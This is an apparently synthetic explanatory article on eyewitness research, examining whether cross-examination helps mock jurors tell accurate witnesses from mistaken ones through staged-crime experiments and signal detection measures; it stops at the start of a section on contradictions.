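# Whether cross-examination helps jurors tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones

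## What would it mean for cross-examination to help a juror, and how is that measured?

In England, Canada, the United States and other common-law countries, each side in a trial calls its own witnesses. The side that called a witness asks questions first, in direct examination, and mostly lets the witness tell the story. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the witness, usually with leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("You saw his face for only a few seconds, didn't you?"), and looks for gaps, contradictions and reasons for doubt. The jurors, who have no first-hand knowledge of the events, must decide whom to believe, and lawyers and judges expect cross-examination to help them decide well. Since 1979 psychologists have tested that expectation by staging crimes, so that they know which witnesses are right, and then asking research participants which witnesses they believe.

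### The legal assumption

American courts rely on cross-examination even when a case depends on an eyewitness's identification of a stranger. The U.S. Supreme Court expressed this reliance clearly in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981). A Kentucky jury had convicted John Watkins of trying to rob a Louisville liquor store, where a gunman shot one of the owners. Two days after the shooting, the police showed a store employee a lineup of three men, including Watkins, and then took Watkins to the wounded owner's hospital bed. Both witnesses identified him, and at trial his lawyer cross-examined them at some length about these procedures. Watkins argued that the Constitution also entitled him to a hearing without the jury, in which a judge would decide whether the jury should hear the identifications.

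The Court declined to require such a hearing in every case. It called cross-examination "the device best suited to determine the trustworthiness of testimonial evidence", and a footnote cited the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who praised it as the greatest engine ever invented for discovering truth. Weighing identification evidence, the majority wrote, is "the very task our system must assume juries can perform". The majority offered precedent for this claim but no data. Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that eyewitness identifications are notoriously unreliable and that juries still find them persuasive. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* in 2012, the Court again relied on cross-examination and jury instructions to protect defendants.

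In *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, a critique of this line of cases, law professor Epstein (2007) replied that decades of research on memory make the assumption doubtful. He noted that mistaken identifications had figured in 61 of the first 70 cases in which DNA testing cleared a convicted person. That count cannot show how well cross-examination works, because it includes only cases in which every safeguard failed. Nobody keeps a record of the mistaken witnesses whom a good cross-examiner exposed and a jury then rejected.

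### Liars and honest mistakes

An inaccurate witness may be lying, or may sincerely identify an innocent person as the culprit. A cross-examiner has much less to challenge when the mistake is honest.

*Mistaken identification* (Cutler and Penrod, 1995), a book on eyewitnesses and juries, opens with the case of Shaun Deckinga, a carpenter from Duluth, Minnesota. Three bank tellers identified Deckinga in court as the man who had robbed their banks, and all of them said they were positive or sure. The jury convicted him of two robberies, to which another man, Jerome Clepper, later confessed. The tellers had seen a robber who looked like Deckinga, and by the time of the trial they believed what they were telling the jury.

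A liar has to keep an invented story consistent under questions he may not have foreseen, and any slip bears directly on whether he is telling the truth. A mistaken witness is reporting what she remembers, so there may be no invented story for the questions to expose. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, point out that Wigmore had liars in mind when he praised cross-examination. This fits the history given by Epstein, who draws on the legal historian John Langbein to trace cross-examination by defence lawyers to eighteenth-century England, where it was a response to the danger of fraudulent evidence and corrupt witnesses.

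Cross-examination could still help with a mistaken witness, but only indirectly, by bringing out circumstances that make an error likely, such as a poor view or a police officer's remark that the witness had chosen correctly. Lebensfeld and Smalarz explain that this requires the witness to have noticed those circumstances, remember them and be willing to report them. The jurors must then give them the right weight. If either step fails, the jury is no better informed about who is right, even if the witness looked uncomfortable on the stand.

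### Staging a crime to know the truth

Real trials are a poor way to measure whether cross-examination helps jurors, because researchers rarely know whether the witness was right. Hicks's 2017 dissertation, *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors*, gives the example of Ronald Cotton, who was convicted after Jennifer Thompson identified him as the man who had raped her. DNA evidence later proved him innocent, but anyone studying the verdict before then would have counted both the identification and the conviction as correct. Researchers also can't correct for such errors across many trials because, as Cutler and Penrod report, there is no authoritative way to count wrongful convictions.

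Psychologists get round this by making the crime themselves. The details vary from study to study, but the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers stage an incident before people who do not expect to become witnesses. In the experiment that Gary Wells, R. C. L. Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson published in 1979, 127 undergraduates each saw someone steal a calculator. Lebensfeld and Smalarz instead showed 128 students a film lasting 88 seconds, in which a man at an airport check-in line switches his bag with another passenger's. The students thought they were in a study of how people form impressions of others. Only afterwards did they learn that the man's bag had supposedly held a bomb.
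2. Each witness tries to pick the culprit from a lineup, usually of about six photographs. Some lineups include the culprit among "fillers", people who resemble him but whom the researchers know to be innocent. Other lineups contain fillers only, so that anyone who makes a choice is certain to be mistaken. Lebensfeld and Smalarz assigned witnesses to the two kinds at random and nudged the hesitant ones to choose, which gave them 64 accurate and 64 mistaken witnesses.
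3. A lawyer, or a researcher in a lawyer's role, questions the witnesses on camera about what they saw and whom they picked. Wells and his co-workers put 25 questions to each of 24 accurate and 18 mistaken witnesses. Lebensfeld and Smalarz used a questioner who did not know which kind of witness was in the chair. That is a sensible precaution, because a questioner who knew might press the mistaken ones harder and so tip off the viewers.
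4. New participants, the mock jurors, watch the recordings and judge whether each identification was correct. The researchers compare those judgments with what they know about the lineup.

Trial lawyers complained that such experiments were too unlike a courtroom. In response, Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989), in *Mock-Juror Belief of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses*, held the questioning in a real courtroom in Kingston, Ontario, one to five weeks after the staged crime. A prosecutor spent 15 to 25 minutes preparing each witness, who then went through direct examination, cross-examination and further questioning by the prosecutor. Half the lawyers had long experience, and half were advanced law students.

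That addresses the setting, but other differences from real trials remain. The researchers choose the mix of accurate and mistaken witnesses, often half and half, whereas nobody knows the mix in real courts. Mock jurors also typically hear little evidence apart from the identification. Cutler and Penrod add that real cases are screened before trial, because the police ignore a witness who picks a filler they know to be innocent, and very unsure witnesses seldom testify. The percentages from these studies are therefore not reliable estimates for actual juries. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because both groups of mock jurors face the same artificial conditions.

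### Telling witnesses apart, or just doubting them

The simplest result of such an experiment is the belief rate, the share of mock jurors who accept a witness's testimony as correct. The belief rate alone is a poor measure of how well jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, because a juror who believes every witness will believe the mistaken ones too.

Courts want discrimination from jurors, meaning that they believe accurate witnesses more than inaccurate ones. Cross-examination would help if it widened that difference in belief. It might instead produce general doubt, which lowers belief in accurate and inaccurate witnesses alike. The two effects can look the same to the defence because both lead more jurors to reject a mistaken witness, but general doubt also leads more jurors to reject an accurate one. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) drew the same distinction in *The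 Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, reporting that jury instructions on the weaknesses of eyewitness memory made people more sceptical but no more discerning.

To separate the two effects, psychologists use signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Suppose every witness seems more or less credible to a juror. Accurate witnesses seem more credible on average, but the two groups overlap because some accurate witnesses are hesitant and some mistaken ones are impressive. On a line from least to most credible, each group forms a bell curve. The juror sets a threshold on the line and believes any witness above it.

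Two numbers then describe the juror. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The second, the criterion c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the peaks. Researchers can calculate both from the two belief rates:

d′ = z(belief rate for accurate witnesses) − z(belief rate for inaccurate witnesses)

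c = −½ × [z(belief rate for accurate witnesses) + z(belief rate for inaccurate witnesses)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, with a percentage p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion gives more weight to a change near 0% or 100% than to an equal change near 50%. A rise in belief from 50% to 60% raises z by about 0.25, while a rise from 88% to 98% raises it by almost 0.9.

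The formulas follow from the picture. If the peak for inaccurate witnesses is at 0, the peak for accurate witnesses is at d′ and the juror's threshold is at t, then the share of inaccurate witnesses above the threshold has a z of −t, and the share of accurate witnesses above it has a z of d′ − t. Subtracting the first z from the second gives d′. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives t − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks.

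A d′ of zero means that jurors cannot tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a standard guide to these statistics, attribute negative values to chance or to people confusing their responses. Jurors may also produce a negative d′ by following a misleading cue, such as misplaced confidence, and believing mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones. A negative c means that a juror leans towards believing witnesses, and a positive c means that the juror leans towards doubting them.

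An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Mock jurors who hear only direct examination believe 80% of accurate witnesses and 60% of mistaken ones. After cross-examination, the rates are 60% and 36%. The table compares this with a second invented outcome, in which cross-examination does improve discrimination. The last column counts the wrong judgments (accurate witnesses disbelieved plus mistaken witnesses believed) that jurors would make about 100 witnesses of each kind.

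| Invented case | Accurate believed | Mistaken believed | d′ | c | Wrong judgments in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct examination only | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 80 |
| Cross-examination, general doubt | 60% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.05 | 76 |
| Cross-examination, better discrimination | 75% | 40% | 0.93 | −0.21 | 65 |

In the general-doubt case, cross-examination hardly changes d′. Given one accurate and one mistaken witness side by side, these jurors would pick out the accurate one about 66% of the time before cross-examination and 67% after it. The gap between the two belief rates grows from 20 points to 24, but the main change is in c, the readiness to believe. For every 100 witnesses of each kind, jurors wrongly accept 24 fewer mistaken ones, which an advocate of cross-examination could fairly call a large effect, but they also wrongly reject 20 more accurate ones. Hicks writes that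 a shift in the criterion changes the type of error and leaves the total alone, which is nearly right here, since the total falls from 80 to 76.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of jurors' general readiness to believe only if the credibility of accurate witnesses and that of mistaken witnesses both follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no judgments; they need graded ratings. If mistaken witnesses vary more in how credible they seem than accurate ones do, d′ can change slightly when only jurors' readiness to believe has changed. Small differences in d′ therefore deserve little trust, even before allowing for the chance variation that comes with a few dozen witnesses.

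### Compared with what?

Even a well-measured d′ answers different questions depending on what the researchers compared, and discussions of this literature often run three comparisons together.

Many of the experiments compare accurate with mistaken witnesses after a lawyer has cross-examined all of them. Cutler and Penrod, reviewing the studies from 1979 to 1989, drew a "truly dismal conclusion" about jurors' abilities from evidence of this sort. These experiments measure how well jurors do after cross-examination, but not how well they would have done without it. If d′ is near zero, the jurors may never have been able to tell the witnesses apart, or they may have been able to until the cross-examination confused them. A fairly high d′ may not be due to the cross-examination either, because the direct examination could have given the jurors everything they used.

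Other comparisons are between styles of cross-examination. The 1979 experiment also made this comparison. Some witnesses faced leading questions and others faced open ones, and jurors discriminated better after the leading questions. Lebensfeld and Smalarz introduce the experiment as an early test of whether cross-examination helps people tell accurate from inaccurate witnesses, but their description shows that every juror watched some form of cross-examination. The result can help a lawyer choose how to question a witness. It cannot show that the better style beats no cross-examination, because the same difference would appear if leading questions had no effect and open questions made jurors discriminate worse.

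To find out what cross-examination adds, researchers have to compare it with its absence. Lebensfeld and Smalarz did so by showing 64 evaluators the direct examination alone and another 64 the direct examination followed by the cross-examination; they found no significant improvement. The quantity of interest in such a design is a difference between differences:

gain from cross-examination = d′ with cross-examination − d′ with direct examination only

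A positive gain means jurors have become better at telling accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. If the gain is about zero while c rises, cross-examination has made jurors more doubtful of witnesses but no better at telling which ones are accurate.

When both groups in this comparison watch the same recording of the direct examination, the experiment isolates what jurors learn from the cross-examination itself. It doesn't measure any effect the prospect of cross-examination has on people beforehand, such as leading a witness to rehearse or deterring a would-be liar from testifying.

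## Could mock jurors tell accurate from mistaken witnesses after hearing them cross-examined?

In the three main experiments on this question, published in 1979, 1981 and 1989, mock jurors who watched a cross-examination were usually no better than chance at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. The exception was in the 1979 experiment, where jurors did somewhat better than chance after the cross-examiner asked leading questions. None of the experiments included jurors who heard no cross-examination, so the results cannot show whether cross-examination helped.

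### Leading and nonleading questions

The earliest experiment, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification* (Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson, 1979), used 328 psychology students at the University of Alberta, 127 as witnesses and 201 as jurors. An accomplice of the researchers, playing a thief, spent 75 seconds in the room and looked at or spoke to the witnesses four times, according to Hicks. Of the witnesses who then picked someone from the photographs, 74% were right. Afterward, 24 accurate and 18 mistaken witnesses testified live, each before a different group of three to six jurors. Half of the witnesses answered leading questions, and half answered open (nonleading) ones.

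| Cross-examiner's questions | Accurate believed | Mistaken believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 84% | 73% | 0.35 | −0.80 |
| Nonleading | 76% | 86% | −0.39 | −0.89 |

The d′ values are the published ones, and c is calculated from the belief rates. Across all 42 sessions, Wells and colleagues calculated a d′ of 0.02, which indicates almost no discrimination. But that figure is an average of two opposite results. Jurors believed accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones after leading questions, but less often after nonleading questions.

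Compared with nonleading questions, leading questions raised belief in accurate witnesses by 8 points and lowered belief in mistaken ones by 13. Jurors' overall readiness to believe, measured by c, hardly changed, so leading questions didn't simply make them more doubtful of every witness. Given one accurate and one mistaken witness, a juror with a d′ of 0.35 would pick the accurate one about 60% of the time, and a juror with a d′ of −0.39 would do so about 39% of the time.

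Later summaries often leave out the difference between question types. Introducing their own experiment ten years later, Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor wrote that jurors in the earlier studies had been unable to discriminate between accurate and inaccurate witnesses, but did not mention the type of question. Hicks merges the two types and reports only a weak overall relationship between belief and accuracy. Cutler and Penrod give the separate figures and comment that leading questions may have a "salutary effect" on jurors' assessments. Real cross-examiners mostly ask leading questions, so the separate figures are more relevant to courtrooms than the overall d′ of 0.02, which weights both types equally.

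The 0.35 should not be given much weight either. If the jurors were spread evenly over the sessions, only about 43 of them watched a mistaken witness answer leading questions, so the 11-point difference amounts to about five people. The jurors within each group also watched the same witness, so the comparison rests on about 21 witnesses per question type, and one or two unusually convincing witnesses could have shifted it. More than half of the contrast comes from the nonleading sessions, in which jurors did worse than chance. It is hard to see why nonleading questions would reliably mislead people. If the true d′ after such questions is zero, the advantage of leading questions is about half as large as it appears.

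Even taken at face value, the better result is not very good. Cutler and Penrod point out that jurors would believe nearly three out of four mistaken identifications and disbelieve about one accurate witness in six. If half the witnesses were accurate, jurors who heard leading questions would be right about 56% of the time.

Jurors in the experiment believed 79.8% of witnesses overall, but only 24 of the 42 witnesses they saw, or 57%, were accurate. Their rate of belief was closer to the 74% accuracy of all the witnesses who picked someone after the staged theft, but the jurors did not see all of those witnesses. Wells and colleagues also suspected that jurors might believe about 80% of witnesses however hard the identification had been. Testing that required crimes that gave some witnesses a much worse view than others.

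### Witnesses with a good view and witnesses with a bad one

R. C. L. Lindsay, Gary Wells and C. Rumpel tested this in *Can People Detect Eyewitness Identification Accuracy Within and Across Situations?* (1981). They staged the theft of a calculator in front of 108 students under three sets of conditions, which Hicks describes. In the poor condition, the thief was visible for 12 seconds, asked one question, and wore a knitted cap that covered the hair and part of the ears. The moderate condition differed only in that the thief wore the cap higher, so witnesses could see the hair colour. In the good condition, the thief wore no hat, stayed for 20 seconds and spoke twice.

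These differences had a large effect on the witnesses' accuracy. Cutler and Penrod report that 33% of those who picked someone were right in the poor condition, 50% in the moderate condition and 74% in the good one. The researchers then chose eight accurate and eight mistaken witnesses from each condition and recorded them answering 15 cross-examination questions about viewing conditions, their confidence and other matters. Another 96 students each watched four of the recordings and judged whether each identification was correct.

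| View of the thief | Identifications correct at the lineup | Overall belief | Accurate believed | Mistaken believed | d′ | c | Jurors' judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 62% | 63% | 61% | 0.05 | −0.31 | 51% |
| Moderate | 50% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 0.00 | −0.41 | 50% |
| Good | 74% | 77% | 80% | 75% | 0.17 | −0.76 | 53% |

The d′ and c values here are calculated from the belief rates. Jurors believed more witnesses when the view had been better, so the 1979 suspicion that they simply believe 80% of all witnesses was wrong in its simple form. But they adjusted far too little. From the good condition to the poor one, witnesses' accuracy fell by 41 points, while belief fell by only 15. Jurors believed witnesses about as often as such witnesses are right when the view was good, but nearly twice as often as they should have when it was poor.

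They were also almost wholly unable to tell accurate from mistaken witnesses who had had the same view. Jurors could respond to viewing conditions and still be right only half the time because those conditions were the same for everyone who saw a given theft. A juror who learns that the thief was in the room for 12 seconds and wore a cap has a reason to doubt all of those witnesses, but no reason to doubt one more than another. In the table, the adjustment changes c, the readiness to believe, and leaves d′ close to zero.

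To do better within a condition, jurors would need some sign of which witnesses had the better memory, and there may be few such signs. *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses' Versus Investigators' Confidence* (Lindsay, Nilsen and Read, 2000) explains that when everyone has had the same view, witnesses differ only in things such as attention and motivation. Those who pick correctly are then likely to remember the culprit only slightly better than those who pick wrongly, and some will simply have guessed well. When some witnesses have had a long, clear view and others a glimpse, their memories differ a great deal, and their behaviour is more likely to show it. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, the correlation between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy was 0.36 among people who had had the same view and 0.59 when the researchers pooled people with different views.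 (D. Stephen Lindsay, the paper's first author, is not the R. C. L. Lindsay of the jury experiments.)

Their own experiment suggests that a questioner can pick up some of this difference. They put 288 students into pairs. One student in each pair watched a ten-second or three-minute video of a man. The other, the investigator, showed the witness a lineup of eight photographs and then asked about the choice, without knowing which video the witness had seen. Witnesses responded correctly 85% of the time after the long video and 33% of the time after the short one. The investigators' ratings distinguished accurate from inaccurate witnesses to some extent, but the witnesses' ratings of their own confidence did so better. The investigators had advantages that jurors lack, since they asked the questions themselves while the witness was making the choice.

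The researchers deliberately showed jurors equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses from each viewing condition in the 1981 recordings. That is the right way to measure discrimination within a condition, but it meant that witnesses on the tapes with a better view were no more likely to be accurate. Giving the view the weight it deserves in real life would therefore not have helped a juror tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Cutler and Penrod call the jurors' apparent success with good-view witnesses illusory, because jurors also believed more of the mistaken witnesses in that condition. That fairly describes the judgments in the experiment, but the same jurors might do better with a more natural mix, in which witnesses with a better view are more often right.

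Suppose 100 witnesses from each condition had testified, with accurate and mistaken witnesses in the proportions the lineups produced. There would be 157 accurate witnesses, nearly half of them with a good view, and 143 mistaken ones, nearly half of them with a poor view. At the belief rates in the table, jurors would believe 72% of the accurate witnesses and 65% of the mistaken ones, for a d′ of about 0.2, and would be right 54% of the time. So noticing the view would help a little. A juror who believed every witness with a good view, disbelieved every witness with a poor view, and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 64% of the time without considering how the witnesses came across.

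In a study published in 1980, 192 more mock jurors watched the same recordings, and half also saw a psychologist testify about eyewitness identification. According to Hicks, these jurors believed witnesses less often, about 48% of the time for those with a poor view and 61% for those with a good one, but their judgments were right only about 48% of the time. Because only the jurors were new, the study adds evidence that the 1981 jurors were not unusually bad at the task, but it doesn't show whether other witnesses would have been easier to judge.

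Jurors also probably cannot be relied on to notice viewing conditions. In the 1981 study, they took account of them mainly when a witness seemed unsure. Belief in low-confidence witnesses rose from 47% with a poor view to 76% with a good one, while belief in confident witnesses was between 76% and 78% whatever the view. Cutler and Penrod also describe trials in which researchers scripted the testimony and changed only the details. In one, 60 students heard a recording in which a confident witness had watched a burglar for either five seconds or 30 minutes, and the longer view did not significantly raise convictions. In another, from their own research, 63% of viewers convicted whether the robber had worn a cap that fully covered the hair or had been bareheaded.

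Cutler and Penrod suggest that the 1981 experiment involved a bigger difference between good and bad views. The 1981 jurors may also have been responding to the witnesses as much as to the facts. Those witnesses were real, and people who had barely seen a thief may have talked about the theft differently from people who had seen the thief well. Jurors couldn't hear that difference from an actor who read the same lines with "five seconds" changed to "30 minutes".

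### Real lawyers in a real courtroom

When Wells, Lindsay and their co-workers presented these findings to lawyers, many blamed the cross-examiners and thought that any competent lawyer would do much better. The cross-examiners in the early experiments were senior undergraduates and graduate students in psychology, who followed a script and did not pursue a point even when a witness gave an obviously inadequate answer. The complaint was reasonable, since following up weak answers is much of a cross-examiner's job.

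Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor recruited 36 lawyers and senior law students for their courtroom experiment and let them ask whatever they liked. The experienced lawyers had passed the bar at least five years earlier, and 12 years earlier on average. All had dealt with cases involving eyewitness identification, and the experienced prosecutors had worked as Crown prosecutors. Most prosecutors spent between five and 15 minutes preparing their witness, and none spent more than 25. Cutler and Penrod's summary of the experiment gives a longer preparation time, 15 to 25 minutes.

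Direct examinations were fairly uniform, and every prosecutor had the witness identify the accused in court. Cross-examinations lasted from about three minutes to over 35 and differed widely in style and content. The prosecutor then usually had the witness reaffirm the identification, and both lawyers summed up. The researchers recorded 18 trials but lost two to technical problems. Of the remaining 16, eight had an accurate witness and eight had a mistaken one. Each group of eight included two trials for each combination of experienced or inexperienced prosecutor and experienced or inexperienced defender. The researchers sent the tapes to the University of Alberta, where 178 psychology students each watched one trial and voted.

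Of the jurors who saw an accurate witness, 68% voted guilty, compared with 70% of those who saw a mistaken witness. Treating a guilty vote as belief in the witness gives a d′ of about −0.06. The lawyers' experience made no difference to the verdicts either. The share of guilty votes was 69% whether the prosecutor was experienced or inexperienced, and the same was true for the defence lawyer.

Jurors thought the experienced defence lawyers did a better job and revealed more flaws in the testimony (6.4 against 5.5 on a nine-point scale), but they convicted at the same rate whether or not the lawyer was experienced. Many of the experienced defence lawyers said that they had had little to work with and that identifications are hard to discredit in general.

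One defence lawyer declined to sum up because he thought he had discredited the witness so thoroughly that a judge would dismiss the case, and the prosecutor agreed. Both lawyers badly misjudged the jurors who watched that trial, 73% of whom voted guilty. We can't tell whether those jurors judged the witness correctly, because the paper does not report whether the witness was accurate or mistaken. If the witness was accurate, the jurors who convicted were right and the lawyers had been too impressed by the cross-examination. The sample was also small, since trials averaged about 11 jurors and 73% would be about eight people.

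The experiment refutes the claim that amateur questioners caused the earlier failures, but it is much weaker evidence that jurors cannot tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones at all. If half of the jurors saw each kind of witness, then given sampling error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 16 points in favour of mistaken witnesses to about 12 points in favour of accurate ones. The 11-point advantage that followed leading questions in 1979 falls inside that range, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

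The real uncertainty is larger, because the jurors judged only 16 witnesses, and another 16 might have been easier or harder to judge. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor checked whether verdicts varied between trials of the same type, found no significant variation, and pooled the jurors. But with so few jurors per trial, that check could easily have missed real variation. The 1981 experiment is somewhat better in this respect, with 48 witnesses and 384 judgments. Averaged over its three viewing conditions, jurors believed about 70% of accurate witnesses and 67% of mistaken ones. Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that jurors were much better than chance at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, at least when the witnesses had seen the crime under similar conditions. It is quite possible that jurors were slightly better than chance.

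### Other differences from a real trial

Apart from the use of amateur questioners, the most common complaint is that the jurors were students. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, reviewed 26 studies comparing student with nonstudent mock jurors and found an overall difference in verdicts in only five. Where there was a difference, students were usually more lenient. Whether the two groups respond differently to the evidence matters more here, and Bornstein found that they did in only two of the 26 studies.

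One of those two concerned an eyewitness. In that study, Cutler and Penrod, with Hedy Dexter, showed the robbery trial with the cap to 321 Wisconsin undergraduates and 129 people from the same county who had served as jurors. The students convicted 64% of the time and the former jurors 60%, and both groups gave the witness's confidence about the same weight. If anything, the former jurors made worse use of the evidence about the robber's gun than the students did. They convicted more often when he had brandished it (66%) than when he had kept it hidden (54%), although a visible weapon tends to make identifications less accurate.

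This is reassuring about students, but the eyewitness in that trial followed a script, so the study couldn't test whether former jurors would be better at spotting a real witness who was mistaken. One result in Bornstein's review gives a small reason for caution. Researchers played mock jurors a recorded drunk-driving trial with the same instructions read either by judges who believed the defendant guilty or by judges who believed him innocent. In one experiment, the judge's unstated belief had no effect on a group made up almost entirely of students, with an average age of 19. In a second, it affected the verdicts of a group that included older adults, when the instructions were the standard ones. Older jurors may pick up more from a speaker's voice. Bornstein doubts that much follows from this, since the second experiment had only 10 to 14 people in each condition, and he is probably right.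 Showing older jurors recordings of real accurate and mistaken witnesses would answer the question more directly than comparing verdicts.

The mock jurors in 1989 also answered individually, without deliberating. Deliberation seems unlikely to have made them better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, a 2025 paper on mock jurors, cites research by Booth and colleagues in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds while deliberating. And if jurors' first votes are unrelated to whether the witness was right, counting those votes won't help. Discussion would have to improve their judgment, for instance if one juror pointed out something in the cross-examination that the others had missed. That does happen in real jury rooms, but these experiments don't show how often it leads a jury to the right conclusion. It could also mislead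 the jury, since the detail a juror points out may have nothing to do with accuracy.

The 70% figure does not estimate how often real juries would convict, partly because the mock jurors had no other evidence. But leaving out other evidence makes for a better test of what jurors learn from cross-examination. If a fingerprint also pointed towards the truth, jurors would appear to be judging the witness well when they were really relying on the fingerprint. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison. Real jurors might demand more before convicting, but that would mainly affect how readily they believed witnesses. It would help them tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones only if trying harder helped, which requires the testimony to contain clues to its accuracy.

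The defence lawyers' remark that they had little to work with points to a more serious limit. In the 1989 experiment, every filler in the lineup fitted the general description of the thief, and the researchers ran the procedure. With a few weeks to study the police file, a defence lawyer in a real case might find that only the suspect in the lineup matched the description, or that an early statement to the police conflicts with the testimony. The experiment therefore tested skilled questioning with ordinary, rather thin material. It doesn't show that a well-prepared lawyer with a badly run lineup to attack would do no better. Jurors might not know what to make of that material, however. In Cutler and Penrod's robbery trial, viewers convicted at nearly the same rate when few of the people in the lineup looked like the robber (63%) as when several did (64%).

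The 1989 design accounts for some of the filtering that real cases go through before trial. Its mistaken witnesses had all picked the innocent man whom the researchers had put in the culprit's place, an error that can lead to a prosecution. They had also all agreed to testify. Asking for that agreement did not weed out mistaken witnesses, since 86% of them agreed, compared with 67% of accurate witnesses.

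Jurors in real cases could find it harder or easier to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Screening is stricter in real investigations, where police and prosecutors drop many hesitant witnesses, including the mistaken ones whom a jury would most easily have doubted. Those who remain may be harder to tell apart than the students on the tapes. On the other hand, Lindsay, Nilsen and Read point out that witnesses in real cases range from people who glimpsed a stranger to people who spent minutes face to face with him. The students differed much less, since they saw a calculator thief for only a few seconds more or less than one another. The wider range in real cases gives jurors more to go on, if they pay attention to it.

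## Why does exposing a witness's errors and doubts often fail to single out the mistaken ones?

Cross-examiners usually try to discredit an eyewitness by drawing out errors, contradictions and doubts. This helps jurors tell who is right only if mistaken witnesses have more of these flaws than accurate ones. If both groups are equally prone to a flaw, a skilful lawyer can make any witness look worse, and jurors still won't know which ones to believe.

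The rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds that the witness is mistaken, given the flaw = odds before × (share of mistaken witnesses with the flaw ÷ share of accurate witnesses with the flaw)

Suppose half of all witnesses are mistaken, and that 60% of mistaken witnesses and 30% of accurate ones contradict themselves. Because mistaken witnesses are twice as likely to contradict themselves, a contradiction raises the chance that a witness is mistaken from 50% to 67%. If 60% of both groups contradict themselves, a contradiction leaves that chance at 50%. If accurate witnesses contradict themselves more often than mistaken ones, a juror who hears a contradiction should believe the witness more.

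Jurors don't know how common a flaw is among accurate and mistaken witnesses, so they have to guess how much it matters. For example, jurors might believe 80% of witnesses normally, but only 40% of those whose contradictions a lawyer exposes. If 60% of accurate and mistaken witnesses alike contradict themselves, jurors would believe 56% of each group, so exposing contradictions would raise doubt about both groups equally. If only 30% of accurate witnesses contradict themselves, jurors would believe 68% of them and 56% of the mistaken ones. Even though the flaw is twice as common among mistaken witnesses in this case, it would separate the groups only modestly, with a d′ of about 0.3.

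### Errors about the surroundings

A witness who gets the surroundings of a crime wrong may seem unlikely to have remembered the culprit's face. Gary Wells and Michael Leippe tested this idea in 1981, in an experiment that Cutler and Penrod describe. They staged a theft in front of 107 undergraduates, who answered 11 questions about peripheral details and then tried to pick the thief from photographs. Of those who picked someone, 48 went through a recorded cross-examination that included the same 11 questions. The questioner moved on after each answer with some witnesses, but with the others he showed that every wrong answer about a detail conflicted with police records. Another 96 students then judged the identifications.

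| Cross-examination | Accurate believed | Mistaken believed | d′ | c | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left alone | 75% | 71% | 0.12 | −0.61 | 52% |
| Errors exposed | 38% | 58% | −0.51 | 0.05 | 40% |

The d′ and c values follow from the belief rates, and the last column assumes equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses. Exposing the errors cut belief in accurate witnesses by half but lowered belief in mistaken ones by only 13 points. Jurors became much more doubtful and got worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Given one of each, they would have picked the accurate witness about 36% of the time.

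When the questioner exposed witnesses' errors about peripheral details, jurors tended to believe a witness less the more errors the witness had made (a correlation of −0.56). When he did not expose the errors, the correlation was −0.03, presumably because jurors had no way of knowing which answers were wrong. The follow-up questions gave jurors true information, which they used, but witnesses who remembered peripheral details well were slightly less likely to have picked the right person.

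The proposed cause is that attention to the surroundings competes with attention to the face. After a short theft, a witness who stared at the thief may pick the right photograph but describe the room less accurately than a witness who looked around and picked an innocent person. This should matter most when all the witnesses had the same brief view. If some had minutes and others only seconds, those with more time could take in both the face and the room, and errors about the room might be a fair sign of a poor view.

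But competition for attention probably doesn't explain the whole result. Cutler and Penrod call the link between memory for details and accuracy weak. If every exposed error reduced belief in a witness by the same amount, accurate witnesses, who lost 37 points, would have needed about three times as many errors as mistaken witnesses, who lost 13. A weak link would be unlikely to produce so large a difference. Accurate witnesses may have coped worse with being corrected, or the jurors who judged them may have been unusually harsh.

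The experiment was also small. If each juror judged one witness, each group had about 24 jurors, and exposing errors meant that nine fewer jurors believed the accurate witnesses and three fewer believed the mistaken ones. Cutler and Penrod report that the difference was statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the percentages does not rule out chance. The experiment is good evidence that exposing such errors makes jurors more doubtful and is unlikely to help them much in telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. It is weaker evidence that the tactic reliably makes jurors worse at telling them apart.

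### Contradictions

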